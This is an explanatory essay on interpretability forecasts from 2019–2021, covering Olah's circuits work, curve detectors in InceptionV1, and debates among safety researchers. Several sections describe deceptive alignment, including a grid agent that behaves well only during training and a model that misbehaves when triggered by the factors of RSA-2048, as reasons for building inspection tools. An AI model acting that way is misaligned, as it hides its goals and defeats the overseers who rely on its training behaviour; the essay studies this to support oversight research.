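# Forecasts of neural network interpretability made in 2019–2021 and how they fared

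## What did researchers hope to see inside a neural network, and why?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained machine learning model, nearly always a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process has adjusted. It is easy to see what a network does with a given input but much harder to find out how it does it. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers concerned with the safety of future AI systems disagreed about whether interpretability tools would mature in time to judge what a powerful model is thinking. They often called the whole subject "transparency". Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to use a network's weights and activations (the values it computes while processing an input) to reverse engineer the algorithms it has learned.

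### A network that reads digits

3Blue1Brown's online lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* uses the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. The network is made of layers of neurons, units that each hold a single number called an activation. The first layer has 784 neurons, one for each pixel, and each neuron's activation is its pixel's brightness. The last layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. The two "hidden" layers in between have 16 neurons each.

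Every neuron after the first layer computes its activation from the activations a₁ to aₙ of the layer before:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The w's are weights, one for each connection. The bias b sets how large the sum must be before the neuron becomes active, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This network has 784×16 + 16×16 + 16×10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 parameters. During training, the network processes many labelled images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations differ from image to image.

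One might hope that such a network works the way a person would explain the task, with the second layer responding to small edges, the third to loops and lines, and the last to whole digits. A follow-up lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, checks this on the trained network. The network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but the weights leading into its second layer look almost random, with a few loose blobs and none of the expected edges. Given pure noise, it confidently outputs a 5. These problems could not be detected from the test score, which was equally compatible with the method the designer had hoped for and the one that training produced.

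### Features and circuits

Larger networks trained on photographs looked more orderly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier named InceptionV1, and introduced vocabulary that later work adopted. Olah and colleagues used "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. They claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. In the digit network, for example, the 16 activations of one hidden layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 16-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, such as 0.6 times the fourth plus 0.8 times the ninth, and the value of that mix on an image is how strongly the feature is present there. The simplest direction is a single neuron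 on its own.

Often a single neuron is enough, and Olah and his co-authors mostly worked that way. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. (The suspected cause was superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.)

A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it active when wheel features appear at the bottom of its patch of the image and window features at the top. A larger circuit for detecting dogs has two mirrored pathways that run over several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and the two then merge into neurons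 that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The same analysis works when features are mixes of neurons. If n₁ and n₂ are the directions that represent two features, written as rows of numbers, and W is the table of weights between their layers, the strength of the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, a sum over every pair of neurons involved.

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah, who led this work, compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. Nobody can read the code without knowing what the variables hold. This is why researchers had long inspected the weights of a network's first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of an image, but had almost never looked at the weights further in. Identifying the features makes the deeper weights readable too.

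Olah and colleagues liked circuits because claims about them can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They acknowledged that such claims cover a very small piece of a model. They thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but in 2020 this was only a hope.

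### Two goals, one behaviour

Curiosity would have been reason enough to do this work. The safety motive came from an argument about goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered networks that do more than apply learned rules of thumb: networks that search internally through possible actions and pick those that score well on some objective. Training selects a network because it does well on the objective the programmers specified. Nothing guarantees that the objective inside the network is the same one. Making the two match is the problem of inner alignment. (Specifying the right objective to begin with is a separate problem, outer alignment.)

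Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers reward it for reaching a door, so an agent that has learned to go to doors earns exactly the same reward on every training maze as one that has learned to go to red things. In a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door, the second agent still navigates skillfully, but it goes to the red object instead of a door.

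A better test would have settled the matter here if someone had thought to include blue doors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah worried that testing covers only the cases in the test data and those somebody anticipated, while a capable system will meet others. He also noted that the language models of 2021 would already answer a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another, although the right answer was evidently available to them.

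Deceptive alignment is the harder case, in which a model pursuing a different goal behaves well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated it with an agent that moves around a small grid for five episodes. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five episodes. The first two episodes are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training rewrites its objective and it goes to A from then on. Nobody modifies it after the second episode. An agent that knows all this can reach B once by going there immediately, or three times by going to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards. It therefore behaves in training exactly as an agent with the right goal would.

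The argument rests on strong assumptions, which its proponents listed. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, have some picture of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. They said that these conditions might be possible without being likely, that systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned objectives, and that the analysis was speculative. If the assumptions hold, though, good behavior in training no longer distinguishes the two agents.

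Evan Hubinger considered how much assurance a clean training record gives in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post from research he did at OpenAI. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on N occasions in training, and every occasion after release is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Starting from a uniform prior over the failure rate, the probability of at least one failure in the next M occasions is M/(N + M + 1). After a million clean trials, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand further uses and about one half over a million. Ordinary testing therefore gives real assurance against random failures, as long as the model has had far more trials than it will have uses.

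A deceptive model breaks the assumption the formula depends on, because it would behave differently whenever it detects that training is over. Hubinger borrowed an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two large primes, that nobody had managed to factor. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors would pass every test, since no tester could write that input. Yet the factors might well appear one day, and checking them takes a single multiplication. The date could also be the trigger. It is also hard to remove every difference between training and use. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a system that is never given anything new cannot solve new problems, which is usually the reason for building it.

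Some researchers also had a more basic reason to look inside. Under the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), whether a system pursues an objective depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system pursues an objective, so these researchers wanted tools that read a model's reasoning directly.

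### Describing, explaining, certifying

Such a tool might do any of several jobs, which require very different evidence. The most modest is to describe one part of a model, such as finding that a certain neuron detects cars. Researchers can check that claim by showing the network pictures or editing its weights, and it holds even if they know little about the rest of the network.

Another job is to explain a particular output, such as why the digit network called that patch of noise a 5. An explanation would trace which hidden neurons the noise activated and how their weights affected the output neuron for 5. It only has to hold for that one image, and a rough answer may be good enough. According to Hubinger's November 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, much interpretability research at the time likewise aimed to approximate what a network does in particular cases, whereas Olah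 wanted to translate the entire network faithfully into something people could read.

Another goal was to certify that a model contains no dangerous reasoning. That claim covers everything in the model and every situation it might meet, so one overlooked dangerous mechanism would make it false. Correct descriptions of car detectors and dog-head circuits cannot establish it, however many there are. Certification also requires knowing what to look for, and Hubinger and colleagues conceded that no general and precise definition of an "optimizer" existed.

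In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described a best case and two weaker ones. In the best case, people would understand a powerful system completely and could be confident that nothing in it is unsafe. In the second, they might understand one part well enough to know whether the model is being manipulative at a given moment. In the weakest, inspection might catch some problems with some probability, and the developers could discard the model and train another. He called this a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. Such inspection would be well worth having, but it would fall far short of certifying that a model is safe. If nobody knows how often a tool misses hidden goals, finding none is only weak evidence that the model has none.

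Safety plans of the period needed a way to certify that a model was not misaligned, or something close to it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared the leading candidates. In the first, developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and people then check it for deceptive or catastrophic tendencies, using transparency tools and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In another, a person assisted by an earlier copy of the model inspects the current one at regular intervals. *AI Oversight*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, where much of this discussion took place, repeats a count that all but two of the eleven proposals depend on something with access to the model's internals that checks for misalignment even when behaviour in training looks fine. The count slightly overstates the role of interpretability,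 since the page's examples of oversight include trick inputs as well as transparency tools.

Hubinger doubted that inspecting a finished model would be enough. He thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned the wrong goal by accident, like the agent that goes to red things, but was unlikely to catch a deceptive one, because the tools would have to work on a model actively trying to fool them. He suggested building the checks into training, so that deception never arises, or verifying some simpler property that rules deception out. One candidate was "myopia", where a model chooses its output by a fixed standard without considering the consequences.

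*Relaxed adversarial training* lists what an overseer might need tools to reveal about a model: what it knows about the world, including knowledge that does not show in its output; which factors most affect its decisions; how it would act in situations nobody can construct, such as being given the factors of RSA-2048; and, if it is searching for something, what that is. The post's hardest condition is that an overseer must be able to verify that a good model is good. An overseer who cannot see inside a model should stay uncertain about it, so even a perfectly safe model would fail the check if it were opaque.

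### From 2019 to 2021

A small, closely connected group developed these ideas over about two years. In 2019 Olah was leading the Clarity team at OpenAI, which was trying to make auditing networks systematic, so that finding a flaw would not depend on luck. Hubinger and his co-authors published their account of inner and deceptive alignment in June of that year. His summary of Olah's views, which he warned was his own interpretation, followed on 1 November. *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal Olah had helped to found. It opened a series of short articles called the Circuits thread, whose best-known early subject was a family of neurons that detect curves. Hubinger's comparison of the eleven proposals is dated 29 May 2020.

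In 2020 OpenAI also introduced GPT-3, a language model that continues any text a user gives it. Olah left OpenAI that December and started Anthropic, a company focused on large models and their safety, with several colleagues in 2021. The circuits his team had analysed in most detail came from networks that sort photographs. By the time of his 2021 interview, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters.

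## What was forecast between 2019 and 2021, and by whom?

People mostly argued about the future of interpretability in interviews, forum posts and comments, and few were trying to make a prediction that anyone could score later. Their statements included forecasts, hopes and plans. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but people can hope for something they think is unlikely, or write a plan that assumes good tools will exist without having a view on whether they will.

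Olah's "microscope AI" is a model that people would train to predict things but never let act. They would study its insides and use what it had learned about the world to make their own decisions. Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI that acts for itself, and that he was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability. Microscope AI is a hope rather than a forecast, so none of Olah's forecasts fails if nobody builds one.

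### Stronger models, clearer concepts

The earliest of the optimistic forecasts came from Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. On 6 August 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, interviewed him about reasons to expect that AI would turn out safely by default. One of his reasons was that AI systems would become easier to understand as they became more powerful, because they would probably learn features that people also use.

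Shah reasoned that the systems of the time were narrow, and that a classifier that sees only one kind of data can do well with features that would be useless elsewhere. A system trained on a very wide range of tasks needs features that work across many contexts, and he thought people had settled on those same features, such as objects, cause and effect, and three-dimensional space, as well as wanting, deceiving and manipulating. He described a technique of Olah's in which a researcher adjusts an input until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. With a future model, he imagined, this might show that the neuron detects whether one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. He expected such techniques to get easier to use over time.

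Shah called this point a lot "sketchier" than his previous one, that gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes. He said part of it was intuition he had no real argument for. He thought systems would eventually go past human concepts, but he would have been surprised if that happened very quickly, and he was mainly thinking of systems up to about ten times as intelligent as people. Sara Haxhia, one of the interviewers, did not see why shared concepts would make the network easier to read. Shah granted that the raw activations would still look like nonsense, as the electrical signals in his own brain would, but he was relying on tools like Olah's to bring out the concepts.

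In the interview, Rohin Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future did nothing more about it. He gave about a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a person can, would arrive within two decades. Both numbers are easy to misread as odds on interpretability. About five months later, in a summary for his Alignment Newsletter, Shah explained that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers would not ignore, and that his more specific arguments, including the one about interpretability, added little to it. He also thought the interpretability argument would be quite weak if AI jumped suddenly from below human level to far above it.

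The same summary notes that Shah's picture closely resembled Olah's, which Hubinger had not yet published when Shah gave the interview. Shah had not known Olah's views on the matter, but he relied in the interview on Olah's work on image classifiers, so the two had reached similar conclusions partly from the same evidence.

### What Olah expected in 2019

Olah endorsed Hubinger's November 2019 summary, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, commenting that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", so it is fair to judge him by it. He asked readers to credit the wider group of researchers around Distill with anything in it that seemed new.

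Like Shah, Olah expected concepts to become crisper as models improved, but only up to about human-level performance, after which he thought they would stay crisp and become alien. His boldest claim was that a whole network could be faithfully translated into code, which was his goal. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, and producing it would take enormous effort, if necessary inspecting every neuron. According to Hubinger, Olah considered his belief that this was possible one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety.

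Wei Dai, one of the commenters, asked whether "faithful" code would reproduce the network's outputs exactly or only capture what mattered. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but did not speak for him, offered a working definition under which replacing the original network with the readable one should not reduce final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights up or down and delete any that made no difference to accuracy, but a simplified approximation would not count, however helpful it was. Almost no one else in these discussions stated a standard that precise. Goh added that the team was attempting such a replacement on a fairly sophisticated vision model and making progress.

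Olah's only forecast with anything like a deadline was that impressive interpretability results should be fairly easy to get "over the next few years", because the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He offered this as one reason for more machine learning researchers to join the field. Hubinger's post does not specify what would count as impressive, or to whom. The forecast was also rather safe, since the field was young and had few people in it.

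Olah's team had begun to test itself with an auditing game, in which one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another must find it. Olah hoped, rather than predicted, that if auditors could reliably win the game, the skill might carry over to catching real alignment problems.

Olah was more definite about the order of events. Some readers worried that understanding models would mainly help people build stronger ones. He replied that interpretability would bring significant returns, and already had, before it sped up AI development, because trial and error was so hard to beat. For example, InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature that all form in one place, and a researcher who knew this might add neurons there to improve the model. But Olah pointed out that someone else had simply added many layers and tried a dozen other design changes, with much better results.

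Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, suggested that Olah was optimistic because he had found a lot of traction on the problem and saw no principled reason why this would stop before he reached full understanding. Olah called this a fair characterisation. His optimism was an extrapolation from several years of progress on one kind of model. He knew the usual objection, that the method would work on vision models but fail on models that handle language, plan, learn by trial and error, or are very large. He thought this a reasonable concern and accepted that his work might hit a wall. But he recalled that in 2013 nobody had expected this much progress even on vision models, and many people had thought it impossible to really understand them. He saw a risk that people would misjudge the whole enterprise by "moving the goal post".

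That complaint is fair to people who once called vision models hopeless and then, without a new reason, said the same of language models. It is less fair to people who only ever cared about the most powerful systems, because vision models were never their goal. Also, no one had yet understood an entire vision model. Olah ended the comment by admitting that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism.

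### The odds Olah gave in 2021

Olah had recently switched to language models when he gave his 80,000 Hours interview. His team had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits in them, which he said seemed quite easy. He saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail there, though he called himself an amateur in the area and thought it reasonable to stay sceptical until someone had shown that it worked.

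Olah was more worried about size. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, less than a millionth of the number in the largest language models. He had several ideas for closing the gap, such as looking for patterns that recur across a network or having a thousand people audit it. But when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked which sceptical arguments troubled him, he named scale first. He said he was "relatively optimistic", which perhaps meant "greater than 50% optimistic". He added that he ought to be the most optimistic person about this research and was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

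This forecast is hard to score, because Olah did not specify what had a better than even chance of happening. It was bold if he meant that people would completely understand the largest models, but very cautious if he meant that the work would be of some use for safety. He also said he hoped for a portfolio of research agendas, one of which would eventually succeed, so that nobody would have to count on any single one.

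His other main worry was polysemantic neurons. He did not know whether larger models would have fewer of them, since a larger model has more neurons but also more things worth representing. He feared that something important might be spread faintly across many neurons, where a researcher studying them one by one would have trouble seeing it.

### Olah's ladder of outcomes

Wiblin then asked how all this might prevent a disaster. Olah described a series of possible outcomes, in descending order of success.

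The first three were complete understanding of a transformative AI system (one powerful enough to remake society); understanding of one part that matters for safety, such as its reasoning about other people; and the mulligan. In an even better version of the first, people learn so much from the system that they become more capable themselves, which is the microscope idea again. Below the mulligan he put an outcome in which people cannot count on catching problems in the final system but might at least have found some in the weaker systems that came before it. That would give society a sense of how common such problems are and how the risk is changing.

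The lowest outcome requires far less of the tools than the highest, but it is still difficult to achieve. To estimate how common a problem is from the number of cases found, an auditor needs to know roughly how many cases the tools miss. If the tools might miss nine cases in ten, an auditor who finds hidden goals in 2 of 100 models learns little about the other 98.

Wiblin objected that finding 80% of the problems would not reassure people who expect AI to surpass human abilities very quickly and a single mistake to lead to catastrophe. Olah answered that he still aspired to find all of them. He also thought that most of these people should value outcomes short of that, because getting companies and governments to coordinate around an abstract danger is very hard, and it becomes much easier once somebody can show them a system being manipulative.

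The ladder makes Olah's overall optimism very hard to refute, because almost any progress would reach one of its rungs. The ladder is useful for describing how the research would be less valuable the less it succeeded, but readers who want to know whether he was right have to judge each outcome separately.

### An argument from the brain

In late 2021, Quintin Pope posted an essay titled *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*. Its central claim is that people "can probably build" machine learning systems that perform well and are much more interpretable than those of the time.

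Pope asked readers to imagine that an alien hands over a collection of AI agents, some about as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. They use something like neural networks, the alien has made no effort to make them understandable, and a community of researchers has a few decades to study them. Neuroscientists had made some progress on brains from much the same position, although the record of machine learning interpretability would lead one to expect almost none. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding and changed how the rat behaved, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later. Evolution had done nothing to make brains easy to study, so Pope concluded that capable and readable designs must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aimed for readability should do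 better still.

Pope counted a system as interpretable if people could understand its algorithms in the abstract, or if they could change its internal states to influence its behaviour in a useful and predictable way. Stimulating a rat's brain can meet the second condition, though the experimenter learns very little about the algorithm. One commenter warned that a brain region may only approximately match a human idea such as "reward", and that ignoring the mismatch would be disastrous for anyone relying on the tool to control a superhuman AI. Another suggested that brains are unusually easy to manipulate because they need a lot of redundancy to survive blows and parasites, and that a network trained for efficiency might lack this redundancy. Pope disputed this, pointing out that developers often add random noise to networks during training. He agreed, though, that reliability in the worst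 case was probably the most important component of interpretability.

His forecast is also about what people could build, and companies might choose not to build such systems for reasons unrelated to whether he was right.

### Doubts about whether it could be done

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan reviewed Hubinger's summary for the Alignment Forum's annual review of older posts, in the edition that covered 2019 and published its results in February 2021. He found the benefits it described mostly convincing. But as far as he knew, the strongest objection to this research had always been that powerful systems might be impossible to understand, and the post offered only one argument against that, which was that better models have crisper concepts.

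Filan did not think the evidence for the claim was strong. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but it was hard to reason about these concepts with confidence while nobody knew how a network constructs them. The technique Shah had hoped would get easier also had a known weakness, which is that a wide enough search for an input that excites a neuron produces bizarre, unrecognizable images.

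He then argued that concepts that are easy to understand may still be hard to find in a system, because people have to recover them from whatever level they can observe. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to recover human concepts in detail from wiring and chemistry alone, even though other people find many of those concepts easy to understand. This point counts against Shah's argument as much as Olah's.

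Filan used the game of Go as a test for microscope AI. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, the system that had beaten the best human players, had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned new corner openings by watching the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything about Go by looking inside the programs. Mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of the very end of the game, but he knew of no one who had found out whether the programs had learned it. He could not tell whether this was only because people hadn't tried.

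Since Hubinger's post, Olah's team had published the first Circuits articles, but Filan noted that their results came from "manually inspecting all the weights and neurons". He did not expect that method to scale, though he thought the field had promising directions and that outsiders had to take the optimists' word for it. His often-repeated "five or so years" refers instead to Olah's proposal that a large part of machine learning should reorganise itself around understanding models. Filan was unsure whether anyone could bring that about, and hoped the results would be known within that time, by around the start of 2026.

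Pace had a different doubt, which would remain even if Olah succeeded completely. In a comment on the 2019 post, he called the idea of turning a network into a readable codebase the size of the Linux kernel "breathtakingly ambitious", but pointed out that programmers usually find it very hard to secure a codebase that someone else wrote without security in mind, even though they can read every line.

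### Too little, too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In early September 2021 he answered questions in an online chat, later released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He wrote that Olah was going to get "far too little done far too late". He expected that by the time somebody had built an AGI that nobody could align, researchers would be showing off an interesting visual pattern from one layer of the network, when everyone would need to know "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not".

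In the same passage he called Olah exceptional for working on anything that could lead somewhere important. He thought the rest of the field was much worse.

Yudkowsky argued that if alignment research continued at its current rate for N years and AGI then arrived, everyone would die very quickly. He did not commit to a value of N. He also expected that the first group to build AGI would have between three months and two years before another group did the same, which would leave little time to improve interpretability tools at the last moment. People well outside his circle came to share some of this concern. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, later wrote that AI as a whole was "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability".

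Yudkowsky's second argument did not depend on speed. Several participants suggested that people could check a powerful system's reasoning or inner workings piece by piece, with help from weaker AI. Yudkowsky said he had never seen a plausible account of how inspecting the parts would let people trust an output they could not check themselves, such as the design of a molecular machine. If he was right, better tools would not be enough even if they came in time.

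One anonymous participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they were starting from different assumptions, and that the other person probably expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier than he did. He had nothing against working on small problems if there were decades in which to solve them. Much of the dispute between him and the optimists was therefore about when powerful AI would arrive and how hard it would be to align, which no result about neurons could have settled in 2021.

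### Plans that assumed the tools

Hubinger's plans from this period depended on interpretability tools. In his 2019 plan for relaxed adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, describes a type of situation, and an overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. Training then reduces that likelihood, so developers do not have to construct the exact input that would make the model misbehave. The overseer has to look inside the model to make the estimate, so the tools must work during training, and they must be able to confirm that a good model is acceptable as well as detect a bad one.

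Most of the eleven proposals that Hubinger compared in 2020 also relied on some check for hidden misalignment. He did not claim that the necessary tools would exist by any particular date. Each plan amounts to a conditional forecast that the system will be safe if overseers can make this check and the other parts work. If the tools never arrive, nobody will be able to carry out the plans, but that would not prove the forecasts wrong.

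The plans needed much more from interpretability than most steps on Olah's ladder would provide, since even a useful mulligan would not let an overseer confirm that a model is safe. The forecasts most likely to come true would therefore have been little help to the plans that relied most on interpretability.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for interpretability research in the autumn of 2021. Olah wrote the call. It implied a more modest forecast, because a funder only needs to expect that more people and money can improve the tools, even if they don't work yet.

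### Turning the statements into claims

Several of these people gave probabilities for the arrival of AGI or the survival of humanity, and Shah did so repeatedly. The transcript of Yudkowsky's chat opens with a quotation from his colleague Nate Soares, who gave an 85% chance of AGI by 2070. Olah's "greater than 50%" is the only probability in these exchanges that anyone gave for interpretability tools, and he immediately took some of it back. Forecasts about the tools rarely included dates either.

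The table restates each statement as a claim that events can confirm or refute. Where the speaker set no deadline, the claim is judged as of late 2026. Some claims are narrower than what the speaker may have meant, because they had to be specific enough to check.

| Who and when | Kind of statement | Stated confidence | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, August 2019 | Forecast | "Sketchier" than his main reason; no number | As models become more capable, researchers find it easier to identify human concepts in them, including deception. |
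| Olah, November 2019, as Hubinger summarised him | Forecast | "Fairly easy"; next few years | By about 2024, interpretability has produced results that other machine learning researchers find impressive. |
| Olah, November 2019 | Forecast | A hypothesis; no number | Concepts become crisper up to about human-level performance, then turn alien. |
| Olah, November 2019 | Claim that something is possible | Firm; no number or date | Researchers translate a whole network into a readable form and substitute it for the original with no loss of accuracy. |
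| Olah, November 2019 | Forecast | No number | Interpretability brings significant benefits before it speeds up AI development. |
| Olah, November 2019 | Hope | None | Auditors reliably find planted flaws, and the same methods then find real ones. |
| Filan, review of 2019 posts | Forecast | "Do not expect" | Inspecting neurons and weights by hand does not extend to large models. |
| Olah, 2021 | Forecast | "Quite optimistic" | Researchers can find and explain circuits in language models. |
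| Olah, 2021 | Forecast | Perhaps over 50%, which he then discounted | Careful analysis extends from 50,000 parameters to models with hundreds of billions. |
| Olah's ladder, 2021 | Hopes, in descending order | None for any single outcome | Separately: people understand a whole powerful model; they can tell whether it is being manipulative; they catch some problems before release; they can estimate how common problems are. |
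| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | Forecast | Stated flatly; no number | When a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, no tool can show whether it is plotting against people. |
| Pope, late 2021 | Claim that something is possible | "Probably" | Someone builds a system that performs as well as its rivals and is much easier to understand and adjust. |
| Hubinger, 2019 and 2020 | Assumption of a plan | None | During training, overseers can tell a deceptive model from an honest one, and can confirm that the honest one is honest. |

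## Why did work on image models make people optimistic?

Much of the optimism in these forecasts came from close study of one network, InceptionV1. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories that include about a hundred kinds of dog. The network was about five years old when Olah's team at OpenAI published the Circuits articles about it in 2020 and 2021.

In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can rigorously study and understand them. They also claimed that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can understand in the same way. Their third claim, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models doing different tasks. They described all three claims as speculative and compared them with three that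 the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form roughly as crystals do, was wrong.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Many researchers doubted the claim about features. Some suspected that image networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive, and that earlier researchers had misread neurons that seemed meaningful. Nearly everyone agreed that the first layer detects edges, but neurons for ears or faces were controversial. Neurons that detect curves fell between these two cases. They were also convenient to study, because artificial curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input.

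The best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, at every position in an image. A neuron "fires" where its weighted sum is positive, and the network replaces negative sums with zero. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then worked through the four that do not depend on reading weights.

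One of these is feature visualisation, the technique that Shah hoped would get easier to use. Here it starts with random noise and changes the image to make a neuron respond more strongly. For the curve neurons the result is always a curve, even when the researchers reward the procedure for producing varied images. A photograph that excites a neuron might contain a curve by coincidence, but feature visualisation keeps only changes that increase the response, so the neurons are unlikely to be responding to something that merely tends to occur alongside curves. The technique reveals much less about images that excite a neuron only a little.

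The team looked at ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves in the expected orientation, while curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker responses. These examples can mislead. Many of the strongest ones for neuron 3b:379 were clocks, so a careless observer might have called it a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to 3b:379, which gives each earlier neuron's exact contribution to its summed input, and then visualized the neurons that had contributed. The contributions came from the clocks' curved outlines.

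Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly 3b:379 responded to each. When the neuron fired strongly, the patch nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases seemed to contain no curve. When the team weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output.

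That is not an overwhelming share for a neuron that supposedly does one thing. The team blamed labelling mistakes and noisy images for the rest, and their pictures of the earlier neurons' contributions did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After hours of looking at curves, he had begun to see afterimages. The team even suggested that 3b:379 was better than a person at finding curves. They may be right, but if researchers trust the neuron over the human label whenever the two disagree, the labels can no longer count as evidence against it.

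For more control, the team drew artificial curves of every orientation and many radii, in different colours and on different backgrounds, and measured the neurons' responses. Each neuron fired only near its preferred orientation, whatever the colour or brightness, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Some simple drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average. These results rule out explanations based on colour, lighting or texture. The tests also exposed a weakness in the neurons, whose activations could shift by several standard deviations after barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve.

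Next, the team took photographs that excited one curve detector and rotated them. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The ten neurons therefore detect the same feature, a curve, at different orientations. Together they span the full circle of orientations, apart from two large gaps. Other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once help to fill these gaps.

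The remaining three arguments come from the weights. The neurons in 3b receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The weights from one of these simpler detectors form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position, and the positive weights trace out a curve. At each point along the curve, the neuron is more active if the simpler detector responds to a piece of curve running the right way, and less active if the piece runs the opposite way. An observer can therefore see from the weights how the neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second method that would make the neurons fire for something else, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

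They also traced the curve detectors' output to the next layer, where the neurons that rely on it respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. If the network had been using curve detectors for something unrelated to curves, it would have shown up there.

Finally, Olah built a curve detector by setting every weight by hand, based on his understanding of how the network detects curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This supported his explanation, because one that left out something essential would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The handmade neurons did not tolerate varied colours and textures as the natural ones did, so Olah had captured the main method but not everything the network had learned.

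Even in the period's most thorough study of individual neurons, Olah and colleagues did not claim that the neurons respond only to curves. They concluded that any other trigger must be rare or cause weaker activations, and they thought their evidence met the standards of neuroscience. Such exceptions hardly matter for curves, but they matter much more for the safety problem that motivated some of the interest in this work, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in response to one rare input.

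### A feature nobody had predicted

People had already found curve detectors in animal brains, so finding them in a network was not very surprising. This left the worry that interpretability might work only for features people could have guessed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by describing fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. One such pattern is the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background, and another is the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

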